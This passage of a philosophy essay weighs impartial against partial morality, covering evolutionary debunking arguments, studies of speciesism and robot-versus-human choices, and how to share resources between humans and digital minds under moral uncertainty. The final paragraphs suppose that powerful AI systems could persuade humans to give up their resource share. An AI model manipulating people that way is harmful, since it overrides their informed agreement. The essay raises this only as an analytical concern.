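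De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that teaching explains how impartial beliefs spread but not why people find them convincing when they think them through. They also point out that thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism arrived at similar principles. In a 2025 article that reuses the title of their paper, Crisp objects that most of these traditions base their principles on social roles or reciprocity, which is very different from utilitarian impartiality. He adds that an egoist could just as easily quote the same traditions in favour of a reasonable self-love.

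### Whether the argument also undermines the badness of pain

Universal benevolence requires the woman to count everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. Kahane argues that this creates a serious problem, because the belief that pain is bad has an even more obvious evolutionary explanation than partiality does. An animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk a belief, the woman no longer has any reason to think that the others' thirst matters. The beliefs about well-being most likely to survive this debunking would be ones that never helped anyone reproduce, such as the belief that the best life is one of celibate communion with God.

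If De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, a parent could equally say that reason confirms her special duty to her child. If they say instead that we are entitled to start from our firmest convictions, many people's firmest convictions include some about their children. So Kahane thinks De Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma: the argument debunks either both partiality and the badness of pain, or neither.

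Bramble tries to defend these intuitions by reversing the usual evolutionary explanation. Perhaps injuries did not hurt our distant ancestors, but those ancestors already hated the feeling of pain because it really is bad. Animals that happened to feel pain when injured would then have avoided injury and left more offspring, so selection would explain why injuries hurt but not why we hate pain.

A simpler possibility is that pain and our hatred of it evolved together as an efficient way of avoiding many different dangers. Bramble rejects this because, on this account, any feeling could have served the purpose, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred in a way that other feelings do not. This objection is not very convincing, since a feeling that selection had made us hate so intensely might well seem to deserve it.

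An impartialist might do better to say that people learn that pain is bad by being in pain, and that nothing they learn from it suggests that their own pain matters more than a stranger's. Kahane replies, correctly, that knowing what pain feels like is compatible with having an evolutionary explanation of the belief that it is bad. But most people would give up a theory about debunking before they gave up that belief. If they give up the theory, they cannot reject partiality merely because it has an evolutionary explanation. Kahane's dilemma therefore makes it much harder to use evolution to argue against the woman keeping her water, though it doesn't show that she may keep it.

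### What the origin of a belief can show

Even a successful debunking argument does not show that a belief is false. Natural selection might have led people to believe they have special duties to their children, and they might also have those duties. Crisp points out that arithmetic was useful to our ancestors too, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 because of that. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply, persuasively, that selection would favour true beliefs about numbers, since a hunter who sees seven lions arrive and then five more is in danger if he adds them up wrongly. But a parent's devotion to her child helps her genes spread whether or not it corresponds to a moral truth.

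Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their argument "persuasive but not decisive", and test it on a case of Parfit's. After a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer, say 32 more years to your 30. Parfit thinks you have a strong reason to save yourself and only a weak moral reason not to, because the outcome would be just two years worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that, impartially considered, the stranger's 32 years provide a stronger reason than your 30. They say that Parfit's view is supported only by an intuition they have already debunked. But if the debunking argument is not decisive, the intuition still has some weight, and when the difference is only two years, a little weight might be enough to tip the balance towards saving yourself.

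Crisp has moved towards their view since 2012. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw away value for no reason, and another where they readily sacrifice their own good for others. The first group now seems to him more open to a charge of irrationality than the second. He also finds egoism less stable because it depends on a view of personal identity that he has come to doubt. But he thinks philosophers who disagree with equally able colleagues should suspend judgment, so he does not claim the dispute is over.

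The argument has less bearing on whether the five may take the woman's water. A restriction on robbery protects strangers as much as relatives, so kin selection does not explain it. It might have another evolutionary explanation, perhaps that people who robbed their neighbours made dangerous enemies, but a debunker would have to show this separately.

### Helping strangers and harming for the greater good

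Psychologists have found that people's attitudes to these two questions also come apart. Much of the earlier research asked whether people would kill one person to save several, and called those who said yes "utilitarian". Surprisingly, people with psychopathic traits were more likely to say yes, although utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, suspected that the research had left out half of utilitarianism. They therefore developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes:

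- **Impartial beneficence** is concern for everyone's good at one's own expense. One statement says that people are morally required to sacrifice a leg if this is the only way to save somebody's life in an emergency.
- **Instrumental harm** is willingness to harm innocent people for the greater good. One statement says it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

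The researchers began with 94 statements, which 11 moral philosophers reviewed. The researchers then asked 960 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, how much they agreed with the 77 statements that remained.

The final scale had nine statements. The researchers tested how well different models fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is good. A model with two separate attitudes scored 0.967, and 0.975 with a new sample of 282 people. A model that treated these nine statements and six others as measuring a single attitude scored 0.287.

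People with more empathy, and those who identified more with all of humanity, tended to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence. So the people most likely to think that the woman should release her water are not especially likely to think that the five may take it. But among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated. Perhaps studying the arguments leads people to accept or reject both, or perhaps people who already hold both are more likely to become utilitarian philosophers.

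The scale measures what people agree with, not what they do. People can agree that one should give up a leg without having to do it, and Kahane and colleagues note that the median British donor gives £168 a year to charity. The results also do not show which attitude is correct. An impartialist might think that empathy helps people see that strangers matter, while a critic might think that it biases them, and the correlation is consistent with both views.

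How people judge one another could also help explain their intuitions. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) mention research by Everett and others which found that people value someone less as a social partner if he would sacrifice a few people to save more. They suggest that this could be one reason why most people reject such sacrifices. Partiality might have a similar explanation. Someone choosing a friend has reason to avoid a man who would leave her in hospital to help two strangers, so people who put their friends first may have had more friends. But this would show only that partiality makes a person a desirable friend. The two strangers would have preferred the impartial man, and neither preference shows whom he ought to help.

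### Why people favour humans

The evolutionary argument about kin does not explain Ruth's loyalty to human strangers. By Singer and de Lazari-Radek's own account, selection would not have produced concern for people outside one's group who offer nothing in return. Williams thought this loyalty needed no further justification, but psychologists have tried to explain it.

In one experiment that Kahane and Caviola describe, 918 people judged whether it would be right to kill 10 healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 2.85 for killing humans and 4.85 for killing pigs. About 65% said that killing the 10 humans would never be right, however many it saved, and 25% said the same about the pigs. In another experiment, with 124 people, the researchers separated reluctance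 to harm the few from the wish to save the many. The wish to save the many was about equally strong for humans and animals, but the reluctance to harm was much weaker for animals, by 1.15 standard deviations.

Differences in mental capacity do not fully explain this. Another 103 people judged the same dilemma with either chimpanzees or humans whose cognitive impairments were so severe that the chimpanzees had greater capacities. The average rating was 6.72 for killing the chimpanzees and 3.64 for killing the humans. In another experiment, 203 people chose between killing puppies to save more puppies and killing permanently unconscious patients to save more such patients. They thought killing the patients was worse (3.10 against 3.80), although they knew that only the puppies could suffer.

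Kahane and Caviola conclude that people probably favour humans simply for being human. But their results also fit Kagan's idea that it matters whether a being could have been a person. The unconscious patients had been persons, and participants may have thought about the patients' families or what the patients would have wanted. The experiments show that, as Diamond and Williams had said, people care about more than current mental capacities, but not that species membership is the only other thing they care about.

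In a study of 257 people, those who favoured humans more strongly also tended to express more racist attitudes (a correlation of 0.32), more sexist attitudes (0.41) and more support for some groups dominating others (0.42). These correlations are moderate, and squaring them shows that differences in racism account for about 10% of the variation in people's preference for humans, and differences in sexism for about 17%. A belief can be true even if prejudiced people are more likely to hold it. Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, says such research is purely descriptive, though he thinks the connection with racism might lead people to question their preference.

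Kahane and Caviola consider a stronger argument, that people favour humans because of group self-interest and discomfort about eating meat, neither of which is likely to track moral truth. They think the evidence is too weak to debunk the preference altogether, and conclude only that the gap in status between humans and animals is probably much smaller than most people believe. This seems reasonable, but it offers little help with the settlers across the valley, who are as intelligent and self-aware as Ruth. None of these experiments asked people to choose between humans and beings like the settlers.

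### Children's choices between humans, animals and robots

If people learn to favour humans as they grow up, young children should do it less. Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom tested this in 2021 by asking 249 American children, aged about five to ten, and 224 adults whether they would save a human or various numbers of animals. Among the adults, 61% chose one human over 100 dogs, and more than 77% chose one human over 100 pigs. Among the children, 71% chose the 100 dogs and 53% chose the 100 pigs. When the choice was between one human and one animal, 35% of the children chose the dog and 18% chose the pig. The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans and animals much as the adults did, so ignorance of the differences probably does not explain their choices. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* notes that other researchers have since replicated the finding in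 Poland.

These results suggest that culture strongly influences how much adults favour humans. They do not rule out an evolved tendency, since some evolved traits appear only at puberty. They also do not show whether the children or the adults are right. Children may see something that adults have learned to ignore because they eat pigs, or adults may understand better than a six-year-old what a person loses by dying.

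*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (2026) extends this kind of research to artificial agents. Preschool children chose between humans and robots, some of which had behaved well and some badly, and then rated how appropriate the choices were. Their own choices generally favoured humans and those who had behaved well. When the question was about following ordinary rules, they rated decisions about humans and robots similarly. When it was about whom to save, they thought it more appropriate to save a human than a robot if both had behaved badly, but not if both had behaved well. The difference between the two kinds of question was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, so it may be due to chance.

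The researchers also did not measure whether the children thought that robots could suffer. A child who saves the human because she thinks the robot feels nothing is not being partial, since an impartialist with the same belief would make the same choice. To test whether people favour humans simply for being human, researchers would need to ask about artificial minds that the participants firmly believe are conscious, and many adults would find that hard to believe of any machine.

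## Dividing resources when the moral question is unsettled

Officials often have to divide resources before the moral questions are settled. Suppose an official controls a vast new source of wealth that both humans and super-beneficiaries want. She finds the impartial case for the super-beneficiaries strong, but she also suspects it is permissible for humans to favor their own kind, and she doesn't expect to resolve the question. Shulman and Bostrom think she can largely avoid the choice, because both groups could do very well with only part of the wealth.

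### Three policies

They compare three ways of dividing all resources:

- **A:** humans get 100%.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, should find C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be over 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share of its wealth would be enormous.

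If C gives humans 90% of what they want and super-beneficiaries 99.99%, it is much better for both than a struggle. With an even chance of winning everything, each side would get half of what it wants on average. Humans would do better to fight only if their chance of winning was above 90%, and super-beneficiaries only if theirs was above 99.99%, and these cannot both be true. The argument holds even if each side is certain that the other is morally mistaken.

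The human share in C is still a large loss by the utilitarian's own standards. If all resources together could support 10²⁰ good lives, C would support 10¹⁶ fewer, more than a million times the number of humans now alive. She has reason to accept C anyway, because she might otherwise get A.

### Whether 0.01% could be nearly as good as everything

Shulman and Bostrom do not derive their figure of 90%. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests that they may be relying on diminishing returns. If so, the figure depends on how fast returns diminish.

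Let *R* be the total resources of the future as a multiple of today's. Suppose first that the benefit to humans is the logarithm (to base 10) of what they have. Policy A is then worth log *R*. Policy C gives them *R*/10,000, which is worth log *R* − 4, so C is as good as A multiplied by

1 − 4/log *R*.

This reaches 90% only when log *R* is 40, so resources would have to grow 10⁴⁰-fold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that people could ever reach about 10 billion galaxies, with about 100 billion stars in each, or 10²¹ stars in all. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and people use energy at roughly a ten-thousandth of that rate. If every star were like the Sun, capturing all their light would provide about 2 × 10³⁴ times the energy people use today. That is 500,000 times too little, but the logarithm rises so slowly that C would still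 be 88% as good as A.

Suppose instead that benefits level off. If *r* is the human share as a multiple of today's total, let the benefit be *r*/(1 + *r*), which is one half at today's level and approaches 1 as *r* grows. If resources increase a million-fold, humans get 100 times today's total under C, so their benefit is 100/101, or about 99% of the limit.

| Growth in total resources | Human share under C (today's total = 1) | C compared with A, logarithm | C compared with A, levelling off |
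|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Million-fold | 100 | 33% | 99% |
| 2 × 10¹³ (the Sun's whole output) | 2 × 10⁹ | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 2 × 10³⁴ (every reachable star) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 10⁴⁰-fold | 10³⁶ | 90% | nearly 100% |

The first row is 0% because this logarithm measures only improvements on today. Someone who also counts the value of the lives humans already have should add that value to both policies. If it is 10 on the same scale, C reaches 90% after a 10³⁰-fold increase, which the reachable stars could supply.

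Levelling off is plausible for people who want long, healthy and interesting human lives, since no such life needs a whole galaxy's resources. But the critic points out that Bostrom, in his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, thought technology might find new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. Humans who moved their minds onto computers could, like Vera, keep turning resources into experience at nearly the same rate. With constant returns, C would be only 0.01% as good for them as A. The 90% claim therefore looks reasonable for people who want to stay roughly as they are, but not for those who want to become super-beneficiaries.

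There is nothing special about 0.01%. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three minimum shares, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

- a fantastically good life for everybody
- a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person
- perhaps 10% of all resources for existing humanity as a whole

If 8 billion people each received a quadrillionth of 10²¹ stars, each would have a million stars, but together they would hold only 0.0008% of the total. Giving humans a 10% share would take a thousand times as much from the super-beneficiaries as C does, and would raise the humans' score on the logarithmic measure from 88% to 97%. Bostrom and Shulman add that total utilitarians do not care where or when well-being occurs, so their share could lie mostly in distant galaxies and the far future.

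### Acting on several moral views at once

The official also needs a way to weigh moral views that she is unsure about. According to *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), the most influential proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, she multiplies its value under each moral view by how likely she thinks that view is to be true, then adds the results. She chooses the option with the highest total.

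Suppose she gives 10% credence to a view on which B is worth 1,000 and A nothing, and 90% to a view on which A is worth 1 and B nothing. B's expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and A's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. B's would still be higher if her credence in the first view were slightly above 0.1%. Critics call this fanaticism, because she would be acting on a view she thinks is almost certainly false.

Adding policy C changes the answer. C is worth 999.9 on the first view and 0.9 on the second, so it scores 99.99 + 0.81 = 100.8 and beats B. C wins only while the stakes on the first view are below 81,000. Above that, the last 0.01% is worth more to the impartial view than the whole human claim is worth to the other, and B wins again. Stakes that large are quite possible, since super-beneficiaries might be extremely numerous.

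The method also assumes that the two views measure value in the same units. Someone who believes in loyalty to humans does not think the human claim is worth 1 on a utilitarian's scale, and it is unclear how to convert between the two scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, list this problem as one of the two main criticisms of the method, along with fanaticism.

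The official could act on whichever view she thinks most likely. She would then ignore the stakes, even if an option were slightly better on a view she gives 51% credence and disastrous on one she gives 49%. Her choice would also depend on whether she counts versions of a view separately. If she has 40% credence in loyalty and 30% in each of two versions of impartialism, counting them separately would lead her to act on loyalty, even though she thinks it is probably mistaken.

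*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes another idea, "Proportional Say", where a view's influence depends only on its credence. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses the simplest way to do this with money. A donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours the far future would give 60% of her donations to the first cause and 40% to the second.

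This method prevents fanaticism, but it misses chances to trade. If the official has 90% credence in loyalty, humans get 90% of everything. Most of that may do them little good, and the super-beneficiaries lose nearly all of what they could have had. The method also doesn't work for the woman with the well, who has to keep or release all of her water.

### Letting the views bargain

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a method that allows such trades. The official imagines a representative for each moral view, gives each of them resources in proportion to her credence, and asks what deal they would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are an option's scores on two views, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the scores if the views fail to agree, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are her credences, she should choose the option with the highest value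 of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

Suppose the impartial view scores policies A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0.9999, the human view scores them at 1, 0 and 0.9, and both views get 0 if they fail to agree. A and B then each have a product of zero, because one view scores each of them at zero. C wins whenever the official's credence in the impartial view is between 10% and 99.99%, even if she may also choose lotteries between the three policies. Multiplying all the impartial scores by a million doesn't affect the choice, since it multiplies every option's product by the same amount. Dividing one view into two identical versions doesn't affect it either.

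But bargaining could give humans more than 0.01%. If the views have equal credence and can agree on any split, the logarithmic measure gives humans about 1.3% of every reachable star. If benefits level off and resources increase a million-fold, humans get about 0.1%. Both shares are well above policy C's, though far below the half that Hong's priority for groups can give them.

The result depends heavily on *d*₁ and *d*₂. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if moral views failed to agree. Suppose the official assumes that current holders would keep their resources. If humans hold everything, any change is worse by the human view's standards, so the outcome is A. If super-beneficiaries hold everything, the outcome is B. The method would then favour current holders, even though their right to those resources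 is part of what the two views dispute. The official could instead assume that each view's chance of getting its first choice equals her credence in it, which seems fairer.

Plant's list of open problems includes how broad the bargains should be, for instance whether to bargain over each decision separately or over many together. He also mentions a regress, since the official may be unsure which method of handling uncertainty is right. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say that which is better is an open question.

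The official may not need to know. If she puts both views on a scale from 0 to 1 before maximising, C wins for any credence in the impartial view between about 9% and 99.99%, nearly the same range as in bargaining. The case for sharing is therefore fairly robust, unless one counts very large stakes at full size.

### How many claimants there might be

It is very uncertain how soon anyone will face this choice. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about digital minds whose capacity for well-being was at least roughly that of a human. The median estimates were a 20% chance that somebody would create one by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

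For many of the other questions, the researchers told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median expert expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion within ten. Some expected much slower growth, which raised the average estimate for reaching a billion to 89 years, excluding those who answered "never".

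The experts were more sceptical about individual minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity. The median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5% of digital well-being ten years after the first digital mind, and the commonest answer was zero. This suggests that an official is more likely to face an enormous crowd than a utility monster. (The answers do not cover all super-beneficiaries, since a mind with ordinary well-being that runs on very little energy would also be one.)

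The median expert gave a 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights would be one of the five most contentious issues in American politics within ten years of the first digital mind. The median estimates were that half of citizens would support giving digital minds basic protection from harm and 30% would support giving them civil rights. Only 8 of 65 experts thought a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad. One argument for a ban was that a sudden rise in the number of digital minds could leave both them and humans without enough resources to flourish. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already thought the subject was important.

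In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also arrives at large numbers, but he counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Such systems could cause political conflict even if none are conscious, because many people would believe they are.

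### Income, votes and reproduction

Ordinary welfare policies could fail quickly if claimants can copy themselves. Suppose a government pays 8 billion humans a basic income of 200 units a year each. A human needs 100 units to live and a digital mind needs 1. If digital minds have an equal right to the income, the payment falls to 100 once there are 8 billion of them, and any further growth leaves humans with too little to live on. A million digital minds, doubling every month, would reach 8 billion in 13 months.

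The government could pay everyone according to need, as the critic's comparison with disability benefits suggests. The humans would then cost 800 billion units, and the other 800 billion would support 800 billion digital minds. The same digital population would reach that number in 20 months, so the fairer payment gives the government only about seven more months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that any universal safety net would soon need limits on reproduction.

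Such limits would violate reproductive freedom if a government applied them to humans today. But Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept them if humans had the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, we would surely restrict how often they did it. A government could require parents to set aside enough money in advance to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. Requiring money makes whoever creates new claimants pay for them, as the woman could fairly ask of neighbours who multiply to get her water. But it lets the rich create as many as they can afford. Permits avoid this, but whoever sets the number decides how large each group will be.

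The test relies on the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The critic notes that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept this principle and still deny digital minds any rights. The principle also allows different rules for beings with different powers, so a limit on copying isn't necessarily prejudice against machines.

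Voting is a more serious problem, because a majority can change the rules on income and property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that giving every AI instance a vote would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. If she made four, each of the five would have a fifth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying herself.

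Splitting one vote among a mind's copies is fair when the copies are new, but less fair later. After 20 rounds of doubling, each copy has less than a millionth of a vote, even if it has lived its own life for decades, while every human child grows up to have a full vote. If copies got full votes after living separately for 30 years, anyone willing to wait could still create a majority. It might be better to protect the human share of votes in a constitution that no majority can change, and to guarantee protections for digital minds too.

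*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. Voting supports this criticism, because "one person, one vote" works well only when it is clear what counts as one person and nobody can quickly create more people.

### Whether the stronger party would keep the agreement

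Policy C may appeal to both sides while neither knows which will dominate, but then lose its appeal to the side that becomes dominant. If justice is only mutual advantage, the stronger side has no reason to keep the agreement once the weaker side has nothing to offer and poses no threat.

But the super-beneficiaries would gain little by breaking the agreement, since taking the last 0.01% would increase what they have by only a ten-thousandth. Even a minor war could destroy more than that. Humans would be more tempted, because on Shulman and Bostrom's figures they could go from 90% of their best outcome to all of it. They would also probably be stronger at first.

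A small temptation may be dangerous if it arises often enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions happen at the usual intervals but on a digital timescale, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. If digital society ran 1,000 times faster than ours and had one serious upheaval every century of its own time, a human would see one about every five weeks, or 800 in 80 years. If each upheaval had a 1% chance of destroying human property rights, those rights would have about one chance in 3,000 of lasting the 80 years.

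Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties build to enforce an agreement. The two sides could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. Or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side cannot build a good enough one. Humans dealing with superhuman minds might have both problems, so they would do better to make the agreement while they can still understand it.

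Another drawback of an unbreakable agreement is that it could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. The official chose to share because she did not know which moral view was right, so it would be odd to make her choice permanent before anybody found out. A treaty could instead fix a minimum that protects each side from disaster and leave most of the remaining resources to be divided later.

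### Designing beings that agree

Humans could also try to make enforcement unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to societies that willingly support minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people, or the British royal family.

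Many people would object to parents who edited their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and designing a digital mind to be obedient. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but programmers must give a digital mind some preferences. Also, a child engineered to be dutiful might have other desires that her sense of duty suppresses, a conflict that designers might be able to avoid when building a digital mind.

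The first reply is right that designers have to choose some preferences, but they could still choose ones that serve themselves at the new mind's expense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI developers have a commercial motive to train systems to prefer servitude. Bostrom and Shulman accept that engineered consent is not enough to protect AI systems. They also worry that someone could copy one unusually compliant mind into a huge exploited class, and they think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

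If minds are designed to agree to an arrangement, their consent cannot show that it is fair, because the designers could have produced the same consent to any arrangement. Minds could be built to accept policy C happily, but they could also be built to accept policy A happily and work for humans without pay. A better test is whether a being that nobody had designed to agree could reasonably accept the terms. Such a being could probably accept giving up a ten-thousandth of all resources to the people who made its existence possible, especially if its own life was very good, but it could hardly accept servitude.

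The same test also protects humans. Bostrom and Shulman expect that powerful AI systems may be able to persuade people very easily. If super-beneficiaries talked every living human into giving up the last 0.01%, the humans' agreement would be no better evidence of fairness than the agreement of minds that humans had designed as servants.
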